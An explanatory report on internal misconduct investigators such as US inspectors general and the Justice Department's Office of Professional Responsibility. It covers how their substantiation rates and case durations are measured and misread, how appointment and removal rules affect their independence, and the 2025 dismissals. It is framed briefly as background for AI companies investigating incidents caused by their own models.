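# Independence and speed of internal misconduct investigators, and what they teach for AI safety incidents

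## What internal investigators do, and how their speed and findings are measured

An internal investigator is an office that investigates wrongdoing or serious failures within its own institution. Government departments, police forces, universities and large companies keep such offices, under names such as inspector general, internal affairs, research integrity and compliance. Their reasons are mostly practical. The records and witnesses are already inside, the employer can order staff to answer questions, and courts and regulators see only a small part of what goes on. The long-standing objection is that investigators are paid by the institution they investigate and often report to its leaders.

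People usually judge an internal investigations office by how long its cases take and how many allegations it upholds. In 2026, AI companies began to investigate serious incidents that their own models had caused, and had to decide who would investigate, with what access and under whose authority. Older institutions have decades of case statistics that bear on those choices, but the statistics are easy to misread because an office does a lot of sorting before it counts anything as a case.

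### The main kinds of office

An inspector general heads an office, usually established by statute, that audits and investigates the organization it belongs to and also reports to someone outside it (in the US federal government, to Congress). Investigating misconduct is only part of the work. GAO's *Inspectors General* (1999), a survey of 56 federal offices by Congress's audit agency, found that auditors made up 45% of the staff and investigators 26%. The offices have grown since then. *U.S. Inspectors General* (Johnson and Newcomer, 2019) reports that they had more than 13,000 employees and a combined budget of $2.7 billion in 2016. The inspector general of the US Justice Department (DOJ), who appears often below, covers the FBI, the federal prisons, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the department's contractors, among others.

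Police internal affairs units are smaller and closer to the people they investigate. The one in Chattanooga, Tennessee, is part of the police department's Professional Standards Division and has eight members: a lieutenant, five sergeants, an administrative assistant and a data analyst. According to *2025 Annual Report* (Young and Kilgore, 2026), it investigates every allegation of what the department calls Class I misconduct, whether it comes from a colleague, a member of the public or an anonymous tipster. The unit also keeps the department's records of complaints and internal inquiries, so any count of cases there depends on the investigators' own files.

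A professional-responsibility office polices one profession within an institution. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) examines how the department's lawyers use their authority to investigate, litigate and give legal advice, while the inspector general handles most other misconduct in the department. Attorney General Edward Levi created OPR by order in December 1975, after Watergate.

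Companies divide the work between compliance and internal audit. A compliance office typically runs the reporting hotline and investigates breaches of law and company policy. Internal auditors test whether the accounts and controls are reliable, and in listed companies they usually have direct access to the board's audit committee. In the best-known case, internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company, found in 2002 that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, and they took the matter to the audit committee.

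### From complaint to discipline

The DOJ Office of Professional Responsibility's *2025 Annual Report* describes in some detail how the office handles a complaint, and most offices of this kind follow the same steps under other names.

Complaints come from judges, prisoners, private lawyers, Congress, other agencies and the department's own staff, who must report any judicial finding of misconduct. OPR also searches legal databases every week for cases in which a judge has criticised a government lawyer. An intake team led by a senior attorney decides whether each allegation falls within the office's remit and is credible and specific enough to check. Most complaints end at this stage, and the lawyer concerned never hears of them.

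If the allegation is not dismissed, OPR usually opens an inquiry, a preliminary review on paper. It may ask the complainant for more information, request a written response from the accused lawyer, and read pleadings and transcripts. OPR itself then decides whether to close the matter or open a full investigation. Only a full investigation can end in a finding of professional misconduct. During it, OPR collects case files, interviews witnesses under oath, and questions the accused lawyer in a transcribed interview. Before finalizing a misconduct finding, OPR gives the lawyer a draft report to comment on.

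OPR makes findings but cannot punish anyone. It reports its results to the Office of the Deputy Attorney General and sends findings of misconduct to the Professional Misconduct Review Unit, a separate body the department set up in 2011. For most of the department's lawyers, this unit decides whether the evidence supports the finding, what the penalty should be, and whether OPR may refer the lawyer to the state authority that licenses them. The lawyer's own office then carries out the penalty. Finally, the lawyer can contest the result before someone else. They can file a grievance against a suspension of up to 14 days, or appeal a longer suspension or a removal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a federal body that hears civil servants' appeals.

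These later steps also take time. OPR closed nine investigations with misconduct findings in fiscal 2025, and by the end of that year the review unit had issued final decisions in two of them. A duration measured only to the date of OPR's report excludes this time.

Other institutions also separate the finding from the penalty, to different degrees. Federal prosecutors decide whether an inspector general's evidence leads to charges, and the agency decides what to do about recommendations. Johnson and Newcomer point out that the law requires agencies to respond to recommendations but not to accept them. Oregon's police discipline rules make the body that disciplines officers responsible for investigating them too. In a company, management normally decides whether to dismiss the accused, or the board does if the accused is a senior executive.

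### Standards of proof

An allegation is "substantiated", or "sustained" in the language of police bodies, when the investigator finds it proved to the required standard. The standard sets how sure the decision-maker must be. "Preponderance of the evidence" means more likely than not. "Clear and convincing evidence" is stricter, although lawyers have no agreed number for it, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require, is stricter still. An investigator who is 60% sure that an officer lied would substantiate the allegation on a preponderance of the evidence, but not if the rules required clear and convincing evidence.

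Internal investigators usually apply the preponderance of the evidence standard, as OPR does. Oregon's police employers also apply it when the officer belongs to a union, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Guide to the LESC Rules* (2023). For officers outside a union, the employer's policy or other law may set the standard.

The definition of misconduct matters as much as the standard of proof. *Attorney Professional Misconduct Matters*, from the DOJ Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), requires the evidence to establish that a lawyer violated a clear and unambiguous obligation, and did so intentionally or in reckless disregard of it. OPR classifies a violation without intent or recklessness as "poor judgment" or a "mistake". In one fiscal 2025 case, a prosecutor insinuated in a closing argument that defence counsel had coached a witness. The trial judge criticised the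 remarks, and the government conceded on appeal that they were improper. OPR still found only poor judgment, because the trial evidence gave the prosecutor a good-faith basis for raising the issue. OPR's misconduct rate for that year is therefore nine out of ten investigations, or ten out of ten if every finding against a lawyer is counted. Its annual report gives both figures.

### Substantiation rates and their bases

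The substantiation rate is the number of substantiated cases divided by the number of complaints received, investigations opened or investigations completed. Offices and newspapers often don't state which denominator they use.

OPR's rate of misconduct findings for fiscal 2026 depends heavily on whether it is calculated from completed investigations or from complaints. With a full-time staff of 18, the office received 2,081 complaints, opened 33 inquiries and opened 10 full investigations. It completed nine of the investigations and found misconduct in all nine, according to CBS News' *Professional misconduct complaints against DOJ officials have increased by more than 50%*, which drew on a report by the department's inspector general. OPR therefore found misconduct in 100% of completed investigations, but those findings amount to about 0.4% of complaints, or one in 231.

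The 100% figure is somewhat uncertain. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Misconduct Complaints Rose About 54% in Two Years* (2026) reports that the inspector general's report lists nine completed investigations in one place and misconduct in nine of 10 completed investigations in another, while the department's reply to the report lists eight completed. The rate for completed investigations may be 90%. With so few cases, a single one changes the rate by ten percentage points or more.

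The table compares OPR's fiscal 2026 figures (using the count of nine completed) with its figures for the previous year and with the fiscal 2025 results of a larger office, the executive inspector general for the agencies of the Illinois governor. The Illinois results come from NPR Illinois' *Illinois executive branch watchdog issues annual report* (2026). Each percentage is one published count divided by another.

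| | OPR, 2025 | OPR, 2026 | Illinois, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 1,666 | 2,081 | 3,907 |
| Investigations opened | 7 | 10 | 211 |
| Investigations completed | 10 | 9 | 228 |
| Substantiated | 9 | 9 | 96 |
| Rate on complaints | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Rate on investigations opened | 129% | 90% | 45% |
| Rate on investigations completed | 90% | 100% | 42% |

The 129% rate is possible because OPR completed more investigations in fiscal 2025 than it opened. Some had begun in earlier years, so the nine findings and the seven openings come from partly different cases. Every annual rate based on complaints or openings has this defect to some degree. To remove it, an analyst has to follow one year's complaints until the last of them closes. That takes years, and few offices do it publicly.

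OPR's rate of findings is far higher than Illinois's as a share of completed investigations, at 100% against 42%, but Illinois's is about six times higher as a share of complaints received. The two offices also handle different kinds of cases. By the end of fiscal 2025, Illinois had completed 501 investigations into fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal pandemic loan program. Of these, 378 (75%) were founded, presumably because loan paperwork makes such fraud comparatively easy to prove. An office that takes on a batch of cases like these will raise its overall rate even if its investigators work exactly as they did before.

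### How screening moves the rate

Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints, 50 of which concern real misconduct, and its full investigations always reach the right answer. With a lenient screen, it investigates 100 complaints, including 40 of the 50 real cases. It substantiates 40% of its investigations and misses 10 real cases. It then tightens the screen and investigates only the 20 most promising complaints, of which 18 are real. The substantiation rate rises to 90%, although the quality of the investigations hasn't changed. The office now misses 32 real cases, and the share of all complaints substantiated falls from 4% to 1.8%.

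OPR closes an inquiry when it concludes that further investigation is not likely to lead to a misconduct finding, so the matters that remain are the ones in which it already expects to find misconduct. We would therefore expect nearly 100% of full investigations to end in misconduct findings, much as prosecutors who charge only strong cases win most of their trials. The rule is also sensible because full investigations are expensive and hard on people who turn out to have done nothing wrong.

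Cases wrongly dismissed at screening normally leave no trace, but the annual report of the DOJ Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) describes one that came to light. A US Attorney's office reported that one of its prosecutors might have had improper dealings with a judge she appeared before. OPR opened an inquiry and asked her for a written answer. She denied it, no witness had first-hand knowledge, and OPR closed the matter. In 2024 a judicial council investigating the judge over other conduct released an order noting that the judge had eventually admitted to unprofessional interactions with a prosecutor. OPR reopened its inquiry, the prosecutor gave a materially different account, and OPR found intentional misconduct on five points, including misrepresentations to OPR itself. Without the judge's admission, the case would have stayed in the statistics as an inquiry without merit.

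Over four years the share of complaints that pass OPR's intake has dropped sharply.

| Fiscal year | Complaints received | Inquiries opened | Inquiries per 100 complaints | Full investigations opened | Full investigations closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,085 | 51 | 4.7 | 10 | 19 |
| 2024 | 1,346 | 65 | 4.8 | 18 | 13 |
| 2025 | 1,666 | 35 | 2.1 | 7 | 10 |
| 2026 | 2,081 | 33 | 1.6 | 10 | 9 |

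Complaints nearly doubled while inquiries fell by a third. Reuters' *At Trump's DOJ, watchdogs gutted as misconduct complaints soar* reports that the seven investigations opened in fiscal 2025 were the fewest in two decades, compared with a yearly average of more than 18 over the past ten years. There are at least three possible explanations. OPR may have raised its threshold for opening an inquiry, either deliberately or because it had lost nearly half its staff. The extra complaints may be weaker on average, since publicity about the department would bring in more letters from people with no evidence. Or investigators may be avoiding sensitive matters because they fear political retribution, as former department staff told Reuters. The inspector general's report does not describe the complaints, so the counts alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

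This is also why neither the 100% nor the 0.4% is evidence about independence. An office is independent if it can open a case against anyone, including the institution's leaders, and finish it without interference. A fearless office that chose its cases well would find misconduct in nearly all of them, but so would a timid office that opened only safe cases against junior staff. The low rate on complaints could come from an office that buries serious allegations or from one that receives many letters about matters outside its remit.

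Better evidence would come from having outsiders re-examine a random sample of the complaints that the office closed at intake, or from comparing how often similar allegations against senior and junior people lead to an investigation. No one outside OPR can make that comparison, because OPR removes names and identifying details from its case summaries to comply with the Privacy Act. The sources of its cases are public. Of the 35 inquiries opened in fiscal 2025, 27 came from within the department (not counting those that began with a judge's criticism), one from a private party and one from a prisoner. All seven full investigations began with a referral by department lawyers or offices. Colleagues probably send better-documented complaints, but this pattern also means that in practice the office depends on the department's willingness to report itself.

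The department's inspector general also investigates only a small share of the allegations it receives. CBS News' *Delayed release of Epstein files triggers calls for internal watchdog review* reported that the office received more than 8,000 tips and allegations in six months of late 2024, and that about 100 of them led to formal investigations. That is roughly one in 80, compared with one in 208 at OPR in fiscal 2026. For the six months to March 2026, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* lists 7,571 allegations and 88 investigations opened, or 1.2%. According to a footnote, the total excludes about 4,523 other calls, emails and hotline contacts that staff judged to be outside the federal government's purview. Including them lowers the share to 0.7%.

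I would not read much into the gap between the two offices. The inspector general takes complaints about everything from theft in prisons to bribery, while OPR covers only the professional conduct of lawyers, and they may not log a "complaint" in the same way. The inspector general's headline statistics also list 42 convictions and pleas and 65 administrative actions for the half-year, but give no count of substantiated allegations to compare with OPR's nine.

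### Why average durations mislead

EconoTimes reports the inspector general's view that long unresolved investigations strain the people under review, witnesses and victims, weaken evidence, and delay corrective action. The usual measure of speed is the average duration of the cases an office closed during the year, and it has two faults that can make a slow office look fast.

The average time for closed cases leaves out cases that are still open, including any that somebody has stalled. Suppose an office opens ten investigations in January. Eight finish after two months each, and two are still running in December. The average for closed cases is two months, but the two open cases have lasted twelve months, so the true average for all ten is at least four months and rises with every month that they stay open. OPR has had a case like this. Its investigators were examining Jack Smith, the former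 special counsel who led two prosecutions of Donald Trump and who denies any wrongdoing, and they expected to finish by the summer of 2025. Reuters found the investigation still open a year later, and one of its sources claimed that political appointees had asked for the investigation to be suspended.

The distortion reverses when an office clears its old cases. The two leftover investigations raise the average in the year they close, so the office appears to have slowed down even though it has caught up. Statisticians handle this by treating an open case's total duration as unknown but longer than its current age, which lets them estimate the median time to closure from open and closed cases together. Publishing the ages of open cases is a cruder remedy, but still much better than publishing only an average.

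Quick dismissals also distort average durations. If an office completes ten full investigations in a year, each lasting twelve months, and dismisses 90 complaints after a week apiece, its average across all 100 matters is about six weeks, although no investigation was nearly that short. An office can lower this average by dismissing more complaints, so a drop may reflect stricter screening rather than faster investigations. Durations are meaningful only when reported separately for each stage, with the start and end points stated. Reopened matters, such as the one about the prosecutor and the judge, need their own rule, because the second review either restarts the clock or adds years to it.

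### Little's law

An outsider can check an office's claims about speed with a result from queueing theory, Little's law, which carries the name of the operations researcher John Little:

open cases = arrivals per unit of time × average duration

Each case adds its duration to the total time that cases spend open. Over a long period, that total is the number of arrivals multiplied by the average duration, and dividing it by the length of the period gives the average number of cases open at once. An office that opens 30 investigations a year and takes an average of eight months (two-thirds of a year) over each will have about 20 open on a typical day. The same formula can check a reported average. If the office still takes in 30 cases a year but reports an average of five months, it should have only 12 or 13 open. If it has 20, the average most likely leaves out a group of old cases.

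The law requires a steady state, in which cases close about as fast as they arrive over the period measured. It holds whatever order the office takes its cases in and however widely their durations vary. If 30 cases arrive each year and the office closes only 24, a backlog of 20 grows to 38 after three years. Dividing the 38 open cases by the 30 arrivals a year then gives about 15 months, but a new case that has to wait its turn behind those 38, at 24 closures a year, will wait about 19 months.

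OPR's separate docket of retaliation complaints by FBI whistleblowers allows a rough test of Little's law. In fiscal 2026 the office received 50 complaints, closed 41 matters and ended the year with 15 pending, which implies that it began with six. If the backlog grew evenly, about 10 or 11 matters were open on an average day, and the law gives an average duration of around two and a half months. But the steady-state condition fails because the backlog more than doubled within the year. At 41 closures a year, clearing the 15 pending matters would take more than four months even if no new ones came in.

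By contrast, published counts show that OPR opened 45 full misconduct investigations and closed 51 between fiscal 2023 and fiscal 2026, so its stock of open investigations shrank by six while the yearly number of complaints nearly doubled. Under Little's formula, a smaller stock can result from shorter investigations or from fewer new cases. Investigators partly control the number of new cases. OPR, for example, decides at intake and again after the inquiry how many there will be.

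## Who appoints, supervises and can remove the investigator

OPR's intake lawyers, who decide which complaints to pursue, work for the same department as the lawyers they investigate. Anyone who can appoint, supervise or dismiss an investigator can influence such decisions without giving an order, because an investigator who wants to keep the job may avoid the most sensitive complaints. The US Inspector General Act of 1978 has detailed rules meant to limit that influence while keeping the investigator inside the institution. Researchers have tried to measure how well these rules work, and the president and the courts have tested them directly since January 2025.

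### The design of the Inspector General Act

In the mid-1970s, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak audit and investigation units at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. A House committee recommended putting those units under a single official who would report directly to the secretary and run no programs. Congress created that post in 1976 and applied the model to 12 agencies in 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Lawmakers were mainly worried that auditors were working for the managers whose programs they audited. The 1978 Act moved the auditors to just below the secretary, still within the department's hierarchy.

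Under the Act, an inspector general reports to the agency head and works under that person's "general supervision". The head may delegate this supervision only to the second-in-command, and neither of them may stop the inspector general from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation. The inspector general also hires their own staff. Congress made exceptions for a few departments, mostly to protect national security. The secretary of defense can halt an inquiry that needs access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, and the attorney general has a similar power over inquiries that involve open criminal cases, undercover operations or confidential sources. Either must give written reasons, which go to Congress.

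The inspector general also reports to Congress, which is known as dual reporting. Twice a year the inspector general sends a report to the agency head, who must forward it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments but not change the text. Reports of particularly serious problems must be forwarded within seven days. The inspector general must also publish any recommendation for corrective action within three days of giving the agency the final version. An agency head therefore hears of a finding first but cannot keep it from Congress for long. Dual reporting has much less effect earlier in a case, because Congress will not receive a report on an investigation that the inspector general never opened.

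The table compares the two ways inspectors general are appointed at the 63 offices under the Act. Seven other inspectors general work under separate laws.

| | President appoints | Agency head appoints |
|---|---|---|
| Offices, July 2026 | 33 | 30 |
| Usual institution | Cabinet departments and larger agencies | Smaller boards, commissions and government-sponsored enterprises |
| Senate confirmation | Yes | No |
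| Who can dismiss | The president | The agency head, or two-thirds of the members where a board is in charge |
| Notice to Congress | 30 days, with reasons | 30 days, with reasons |

Congress has strengthened the removal rule twice. The 1978 Act only required the president to tell both houses the reasons for a dismissal. In 2008 Congress added 30 days' advance notice. In 2022 it required a "substantive rationale" and details of any inquiry into the inspector general. It also limited the president's power to put an inspector general on leave instead of dismissing them. The Washington Times (2025) links the 2022 change to Donald Trump's dismissal of two inspectors general in 2020, when he told Congress little more than that he had lost confidence in them.

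Under these rules, a president can dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason after putting the reason in writing and waiting 30 days, and Congress has no vote. The Postal Service's inspector general is better protected, because removal requires a cause such as neglect of duty and the agreement of seven of the nine postal governors.

### Appointment route and output

Presidential appointment plausibly makes an inspector general more independent of the agency, because the department's secretary did not choose the inspector general and cannot dismiss them. The opposing view is that it makes the post a political prize. To look for evidence, Kempf and Cabrera (2019), in *The De Facto Independence of Federal Offices of Inspector General*, counted the audits completed and investigations closed in 21 semiannual reports from each of 54 federal offices, covering April 2005 to September 2015.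 They reasoned that if the law insulates an office from politics, its output should not change when the president, the majority in Congress or the agency's leadership changes.

Offices with heads appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate produced more than offices with heads appointed by the agency. Output also varied with who was president and how close the office was to the president, although audits and investigations followed different patterns. Kempf and Cabrera stress that they found no sign that anyone directed the offices' work. A new president may bring new priorities, money or programs to audit, any of which could change output without improper pressure.

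Differences in office size make the two appointment routes hard to compare. Presidential appointees run the offices at the big departments, while agency heads mostly choose inspectors general for small bodies. If one office has 300 staff and closes 600 investigations a year, and another has ten staff and closes 25, the large office closes 24 times as many in total but fewer per employee (2 versus 2.5). Kempf and Cabrera's definition of independence takes an office's available staff into account. But statistical adjustment can only partly separate the effects of appointment route and size, because the two are closely linked and few small offices have presidential appointees.

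A better comparison would follow individual offices before and after their appointment method changed. Congress moved the inspectors general of the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office to presidential appointment in 2014, and later did the same at the Federal Communications Commission. If appointment matters in itself, each office's output per employee should have changed after its first presidential appointee arrived. This test would still be imperfect, because Congress may have chosen those offices when it was already giving them more attention and money.

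A count of closed investigations also does not measure accuracy. An investigation that cleared a guilty manager counts the same as one that caught him, and an office under pressure could raise its count by closing difficult cases early.

### Political appointees and money recovered

In *Political appointees as barriers to government efficiency and effectiveness*, Hudak and Wallack (2016) of the Brookings Institution measured how politicized each agency was, rather than how its inspector general was appointed. They divided the money each inspector general's office recovered through audits and investigations in a year by the office's budget, and averaged this return over 2004 to 2014. They then compared it with three measures of politicization: the agency's ratio of political appointees to career managers, its number of political appointees, and the number of those confirmed by the Senate.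 Higher values of each measure were associated with lower returns, most strongly for the number of Senate-confirmed appointees.

Hudak and Wallack attribute this to obstruction. Appointees who want to protect the administration can answer slowly, withhold staff or hand over incomplete records. In interviews, inspectors general said such obstruction was a larger daily concern than politically minded colleagues. In 2014, 47 of the 72 inspectors general signed a letter to Congress complaining that agencies refused or delayed access to documents.

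The correlations may also arise because some agencies have far more money to recover than others. The Social Security Administration's office had the highest average return, at $39.80 per budget dollar, followed by Veterans Affairs at $31. Both agencies pay benefits to millions of people and are among the three least politicized in the data. The Justice Department's inspector general returned $1.60, which is unsurprising because that office spends much of its effort on misconduct by prison staff and federal agents. Housing and Urban Development does not fit this explanation or Hudak and Wallack's, since it ranked third on both returns and politicization.

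Hudak and Wallack then asked whether larger offices resist political influence better, and the answer depended on how they measured size. When they split the offices by number of employees, the correlation between Senate-confirmed appointees and returns was −0.22 in small offices and −0.40 in large ones, the opposite of what they had expected. When they split the offices by staff relative to the agency's staff, the effect of Senate-confirmed appointees was more than four times greater in the understaffed offices. The relative measure is reasonable, since ten investigators can watch a small agency but not a large one. But only a handful of offices are above the average ratio, so one unusual office could considerably change the result for the well-staffed group. Hudak and Wallack recommend more staff for inspectors general based on this comparison, but it is weak evidence that staffing protects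 against political pressure.

Recovered money also doesn't measure most of what this report covers. Hudak and Wallack acknowledge that their measure omits performance reviews, non-monetary penalties and deterrence. The measure also depends partly on the agency, because they used the sum management had agreed to when realized savings were not available. In those cases, an agency that disputes audits lowers its inspector general's score even if the auditors were right.

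### Vacancies and acting inspectors general

Presidential appointment tends to be slower. GAO reported in 2018 that 53 of the 64 active offices under the Act had been without a permanent head at some point in fiscal years 2007 to 2016. Twenty of the 32 offices with presidential appointees were without one for more than a year in total, compared with 12 of the 32 whose heads the agency appoints. The State Department had no permanent inspector general for more than five and a half years, and for most of that time neither of the two presidents who held office nominated anyone.

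An acting inspector general runs the office during a vacancy, with the full statutory powers of the post. Independence is most clearly at risk when the acting head wants the permanent job, because the officials who influence the appointment may be the ones under investigation. Hudak and Wallack describe the case of Charles Edwards, who sought the nomination while serving as acting inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security. A Senate subcommittee concluded in 2014 that he had edited or delayed reports to accommodate department officials and had taken legal advice from the department's lawyers instead of his own office's. Hudak and Wallack call the example extreme, but it shows that hopes for promotion can influence an investigator even without a threat of dismissal.

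GAO surveyed acting inspectors general and employees to find out how typical such problems are. All nine acting inspectors general who responded, each from an office with a vacancy of more than a year, said that their temporary status had no effect on how promptly the office completed its reports. Based on a random sample of 185 employees from ten offices with long vacancies, GAO estimated that almost a quarter of employees saw a negative effect on timeliness, and a similar share saw one on the handling of high-risk issues. About 36% thought that morale had suffered. Between 49% and 69% saw no effect, depending on the aspect of planning or carrying out work. Some employees preferred the acting head, who was usually a career colleague and already knew the office.

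Permanent inspectors general distinguished between being independent and appearing independent. Of the 49 who answered, 30 said that an acting head is not inherently less independent and 13 said that one is. When GAO asked about appearance, 30 thought that an acting head looks less independent and 13 did not.

These opinions come from people with a stake in the answer. An acting head is unlikely to tell auditors that he went easy on his superiors, and employees who disliked their acting head may have blamed the vacancy for ordinary bad management. GAO did not compare how long cases took before and during a vacancy. Kempf and Cabrera found that the offices with presidential appointees produced more, even though GAO's figures show that those offices had longer gaps in leadership over nearly the same decade. This suggests that size strongly influenced the output counts or that a vacancy does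 little to lower them.

In 2022 Congress limited who can serve as an acting inspector general. An inspector general appointed by the president can now name a first assistant, who takes over automatically if the post falls vacant. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice before choosing someone else, and that person must have recently worked in an inspector general's office. When GAO wrote its report, the requirement to notify Congress of a removal did not cover acting inspectors general.

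### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed inspectors general by short emails, without notifying Congress. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 dismissals, and FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* counts 17. Trump told reporters that some people thought certain inspectors general were unfair or not doing their jobs, and that dismissing them was "a very standard thing to do". The White House called them "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to the news outlet Government Executive (2025).

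Eight of those dismissed sued to get their jobs back, led by Robert Storch, the former Defense Department inspector general. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump fires HHS inspector general* records that Judge Ana Reyes refused to reinstate them immediately in a ten-minute hearing on 14 February and threatened them with sanctions unless they withdrew their emergency motion.

In September 2025 Reyes ruled that the president had obviously violated the Act, since he had given Congress neither notice nor a valid reason. She still refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general. A court normally grants an injunction at this stage only if the plaintiffs would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress the notice and dismissed them again 30 days later, and Reyes held that losing 30 days of work is not irreparable harm, Bloomberg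 Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports. She postponed ruling on their claim for back pay until the Supreme Court had decided a related case. *Storch v. Hegseth*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on the case, still listed it as ongoing in August 2026.

Mark Greenblatt had been inspector general at the Interior Department and chair of the inspectors general's council. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs* (2025), he welcomed the finding that the dismissals were unlawful and noted that Reyes had not ruled on the larger question of whether the Constitution allows Congress to impose the notice rule at all.

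The ruling showed that a court can restore little after a violation of the Act's notice rule, because the rule protects only a 30-day period. Congress loses more than the inspector general does, because its members could have used those 30 days to question the stated reasons for the removal, call the inspector general to testify, or ask what would happen to open investigations. But Congress was not a party to the lawsuit, and the inspectors general could not recover that opportunity for it.

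### *Trump v. Slaughter* and the case for presidential control

The related case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerned the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection and antitrust regulator whose members the president could dismiss only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance". Trump dismissed two of its commissioners in March 2025 without claiming any of those grounds. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the restriction was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed it.

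The majority argues from the Constitution's grant of executive power to one president. Nobody can run the government alone, so officers exercise that power on the president's behalf, and the president must be able to dismiss those he can no longer answer for. Voters can then blame or reward one person. The justices add that an agency shielded from the president is still subject to politics, and often becomes more obedient to Congress.

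This argument is serious when applied to inspectors general. They can issue subpoenas and damage careers, and voters do not elect them. Most serve without a fixed term, so a biased or slow inspector general with firm tenure could stay for many years. A committee of their peers reviews allegations against them but cannot dismiss anyone. Because they report to Congress, legislators from the opposing party can also use them against the president. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, argued in the Storch case that the Supreme Court's exceptions to the president's removal power do not cover inspectors general. Its brief supported Eric Soskin, a former inspector general at the Department of Transportation. The Edwards case also suggests that someone needs the power to remove the head of such an office quickly.

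However, the accountability argument is weaker for an inspector general than for a trade commissioner. A commissioner makes rules and imposes penalties, so a president who cannot dismiss one loses control of policy. An inspector general only makes recommendations, which the agency may reject. Dismissing an inspector general mainly gives the president control over information about his own administration, and voters need that information to hold him responsible for what his officials do.

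The Court did not rule on inspectors general, and its opinion offers support to both sides. The majority notes that not every office carries executive power, and cites an earlier case that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue on the government's behalf. Inspectors general could rely on that passage because they mainly produce information. But the majority also describes investigative powers as typically executive when it criticizes *Humphrey's Executor*, and inspectors general investigate private contractors and grant recipients as well as civil servants.

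The removal rules also differ. The president could fire the trade commissioners only if they had done something wrong, whereas the Inspector General Act just requires a 30-day wait and an explanation. A judge could find that this leaves the president's removal power intact. But the majority quotes James Madison's view that Congress may not "diminish or modify" that power, and a required wait arguably modifies it.

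Inspectors general whom agency heads appoint may be in a different position. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court did not expressly address "inferior officers", who work under a superior and whose appointment Congress may give to a department head. Earlier decisions let Congress restrict the removal of some of these officers, but it is uncertain whether Congress still can. The Postal Service's inspector general has the strongest protection against removal of any under the Act, and so may lose the most if a later ruling rejects such restrictions.

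### The 2026 dispute over closer ties to the administration

In 2026, the debate over inspectors general has widened from their dismissal to their role in carrying out an administration's policies. According to the Congressional Research Service, executive branch leaders have involved inspector general offices more closely in running agency programs. Press reports indicate that some offices now have political appointees in management jobs below the inspector general, a marked break with past practice.

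Some of this involvement is arguably justified. Fraud in the pandemic relief programs was so extensive that both the Biden and second Trump administrations had inspectors general help design anti-fraud measures. Stopping a fraudulent payment is much cheaper than recovering it later, and the Act has always required inspectors general to prevent fraud as well as detect it. The Fraud Prevention and Accountability Act, a bill before Congress, would extend the data analysis that inspectors general developed during the pandemic to more programs and house it permanently in the Treasury.

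An inspector general who helped design an anti-fraud screening system will later have to audit it, and if the system has failed, a critical audit would mean admitting a personal error. Congress removed program responsibilities from inspectors general in the 1970s for this reason. Political appointees in the office can also skew which cases it investigates. A manager who shares the administration's goals may sincerely believe that fraud by benefit claimants matters more than misconduct by senior officials, and reassign investigators accordingly. The office could then examine the agency's leaders much less while doing as much work as before.

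The Congressional Research Service cites an early analysis that found some offices issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than their historical averages. Political pressure could explain the drop, but many offices also lost staff or had no permanent head during those months, and either problem could have reduced output on its own.

### Reform proposals

GAO asked permanent inspectors general how to make acting ones more independent. Twelve wrote suggestions, and seven of them asked for faster appointments. One proposed a 180-day deadline for naming a candidate. Others suggested barring acting heads from the permanent job, disclosing whether an acting head was a candidate, or giving acting heads the same legal protection as permanent ones. Congress adopted part of what they wanted in the 2022 law, which requires the president to report to Congress when a post stays vacant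 for a long time without a nominee.

Barring acting heads from promotion to the permanent job would remove the temptation that Edwards faced, but it would also exclude many of the best-qualified candidates, since acting heads usually come from inside the office. Requiring acting heads to disclose that they have applied for the job would be less drastic, and would at least let Congress take the application into account when reading their reports.

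A more ambitious proposal would let a president dismiss an inspector general only for cause, as with the commissioners in *Slaughter*. Supporters argue that this would prevent political dismissals, while opponents argue that it would protect poor performers. After the Court's decision, such a law would probably be challenged immediately, at least for inspectors general whom the president appoints. Proposals that leave the removal power alone, such as deadlines for nominations or limits on who may serve as acting head, are legally safer. The justices also noted that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work. Congress could therefore move investigators into the legislative branch, as it did with GAO, but they would then be outsiders to the agencies and might lose the easy access to records and staff that makes internal investigators useful.

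### Effects on speed and substantiation

None of the three studies measured how long individual cases took or what share of allegations an office substantiated. Kempf and Cabrera counted closed cases, Hudak and Wallack measured dollar amounts, and GAO collected opinions.

The evidence on speed comes mostly from individual cases. Edwards delayed reports for officials whose support he wanted, so a reporting line can slow an investigation. The alleged request to suspend OPR's Jack Smith investigation would be a second example, but it is unconfirmed. In GAO's survey, a sizeable minority of employees noticed delays under acting heads. We don't know how often such delays happen or how many weeks they add on average. Independence could also lengthen investigations, because an inspector general with secure tenure can pursue a complicated case against a senior official that a more cautious colleague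 would close.

It is unclear whether firmer protection for an investigator raises or lowers the share of allegations substantiated. Suppose an office investigates 20 routine cases a year and substantiates 16 of them (80%). A new inspector general with firmer protection gets the same results on routine cases, but also takes on ten difficult cases against senior officials and substantiates three. The rate falls to 19 out of 30 (63%), although the office has caught more wrongdoing. A falling rate could also mean that a compliant new head had started to clear people who deserved a finding of misconduct.

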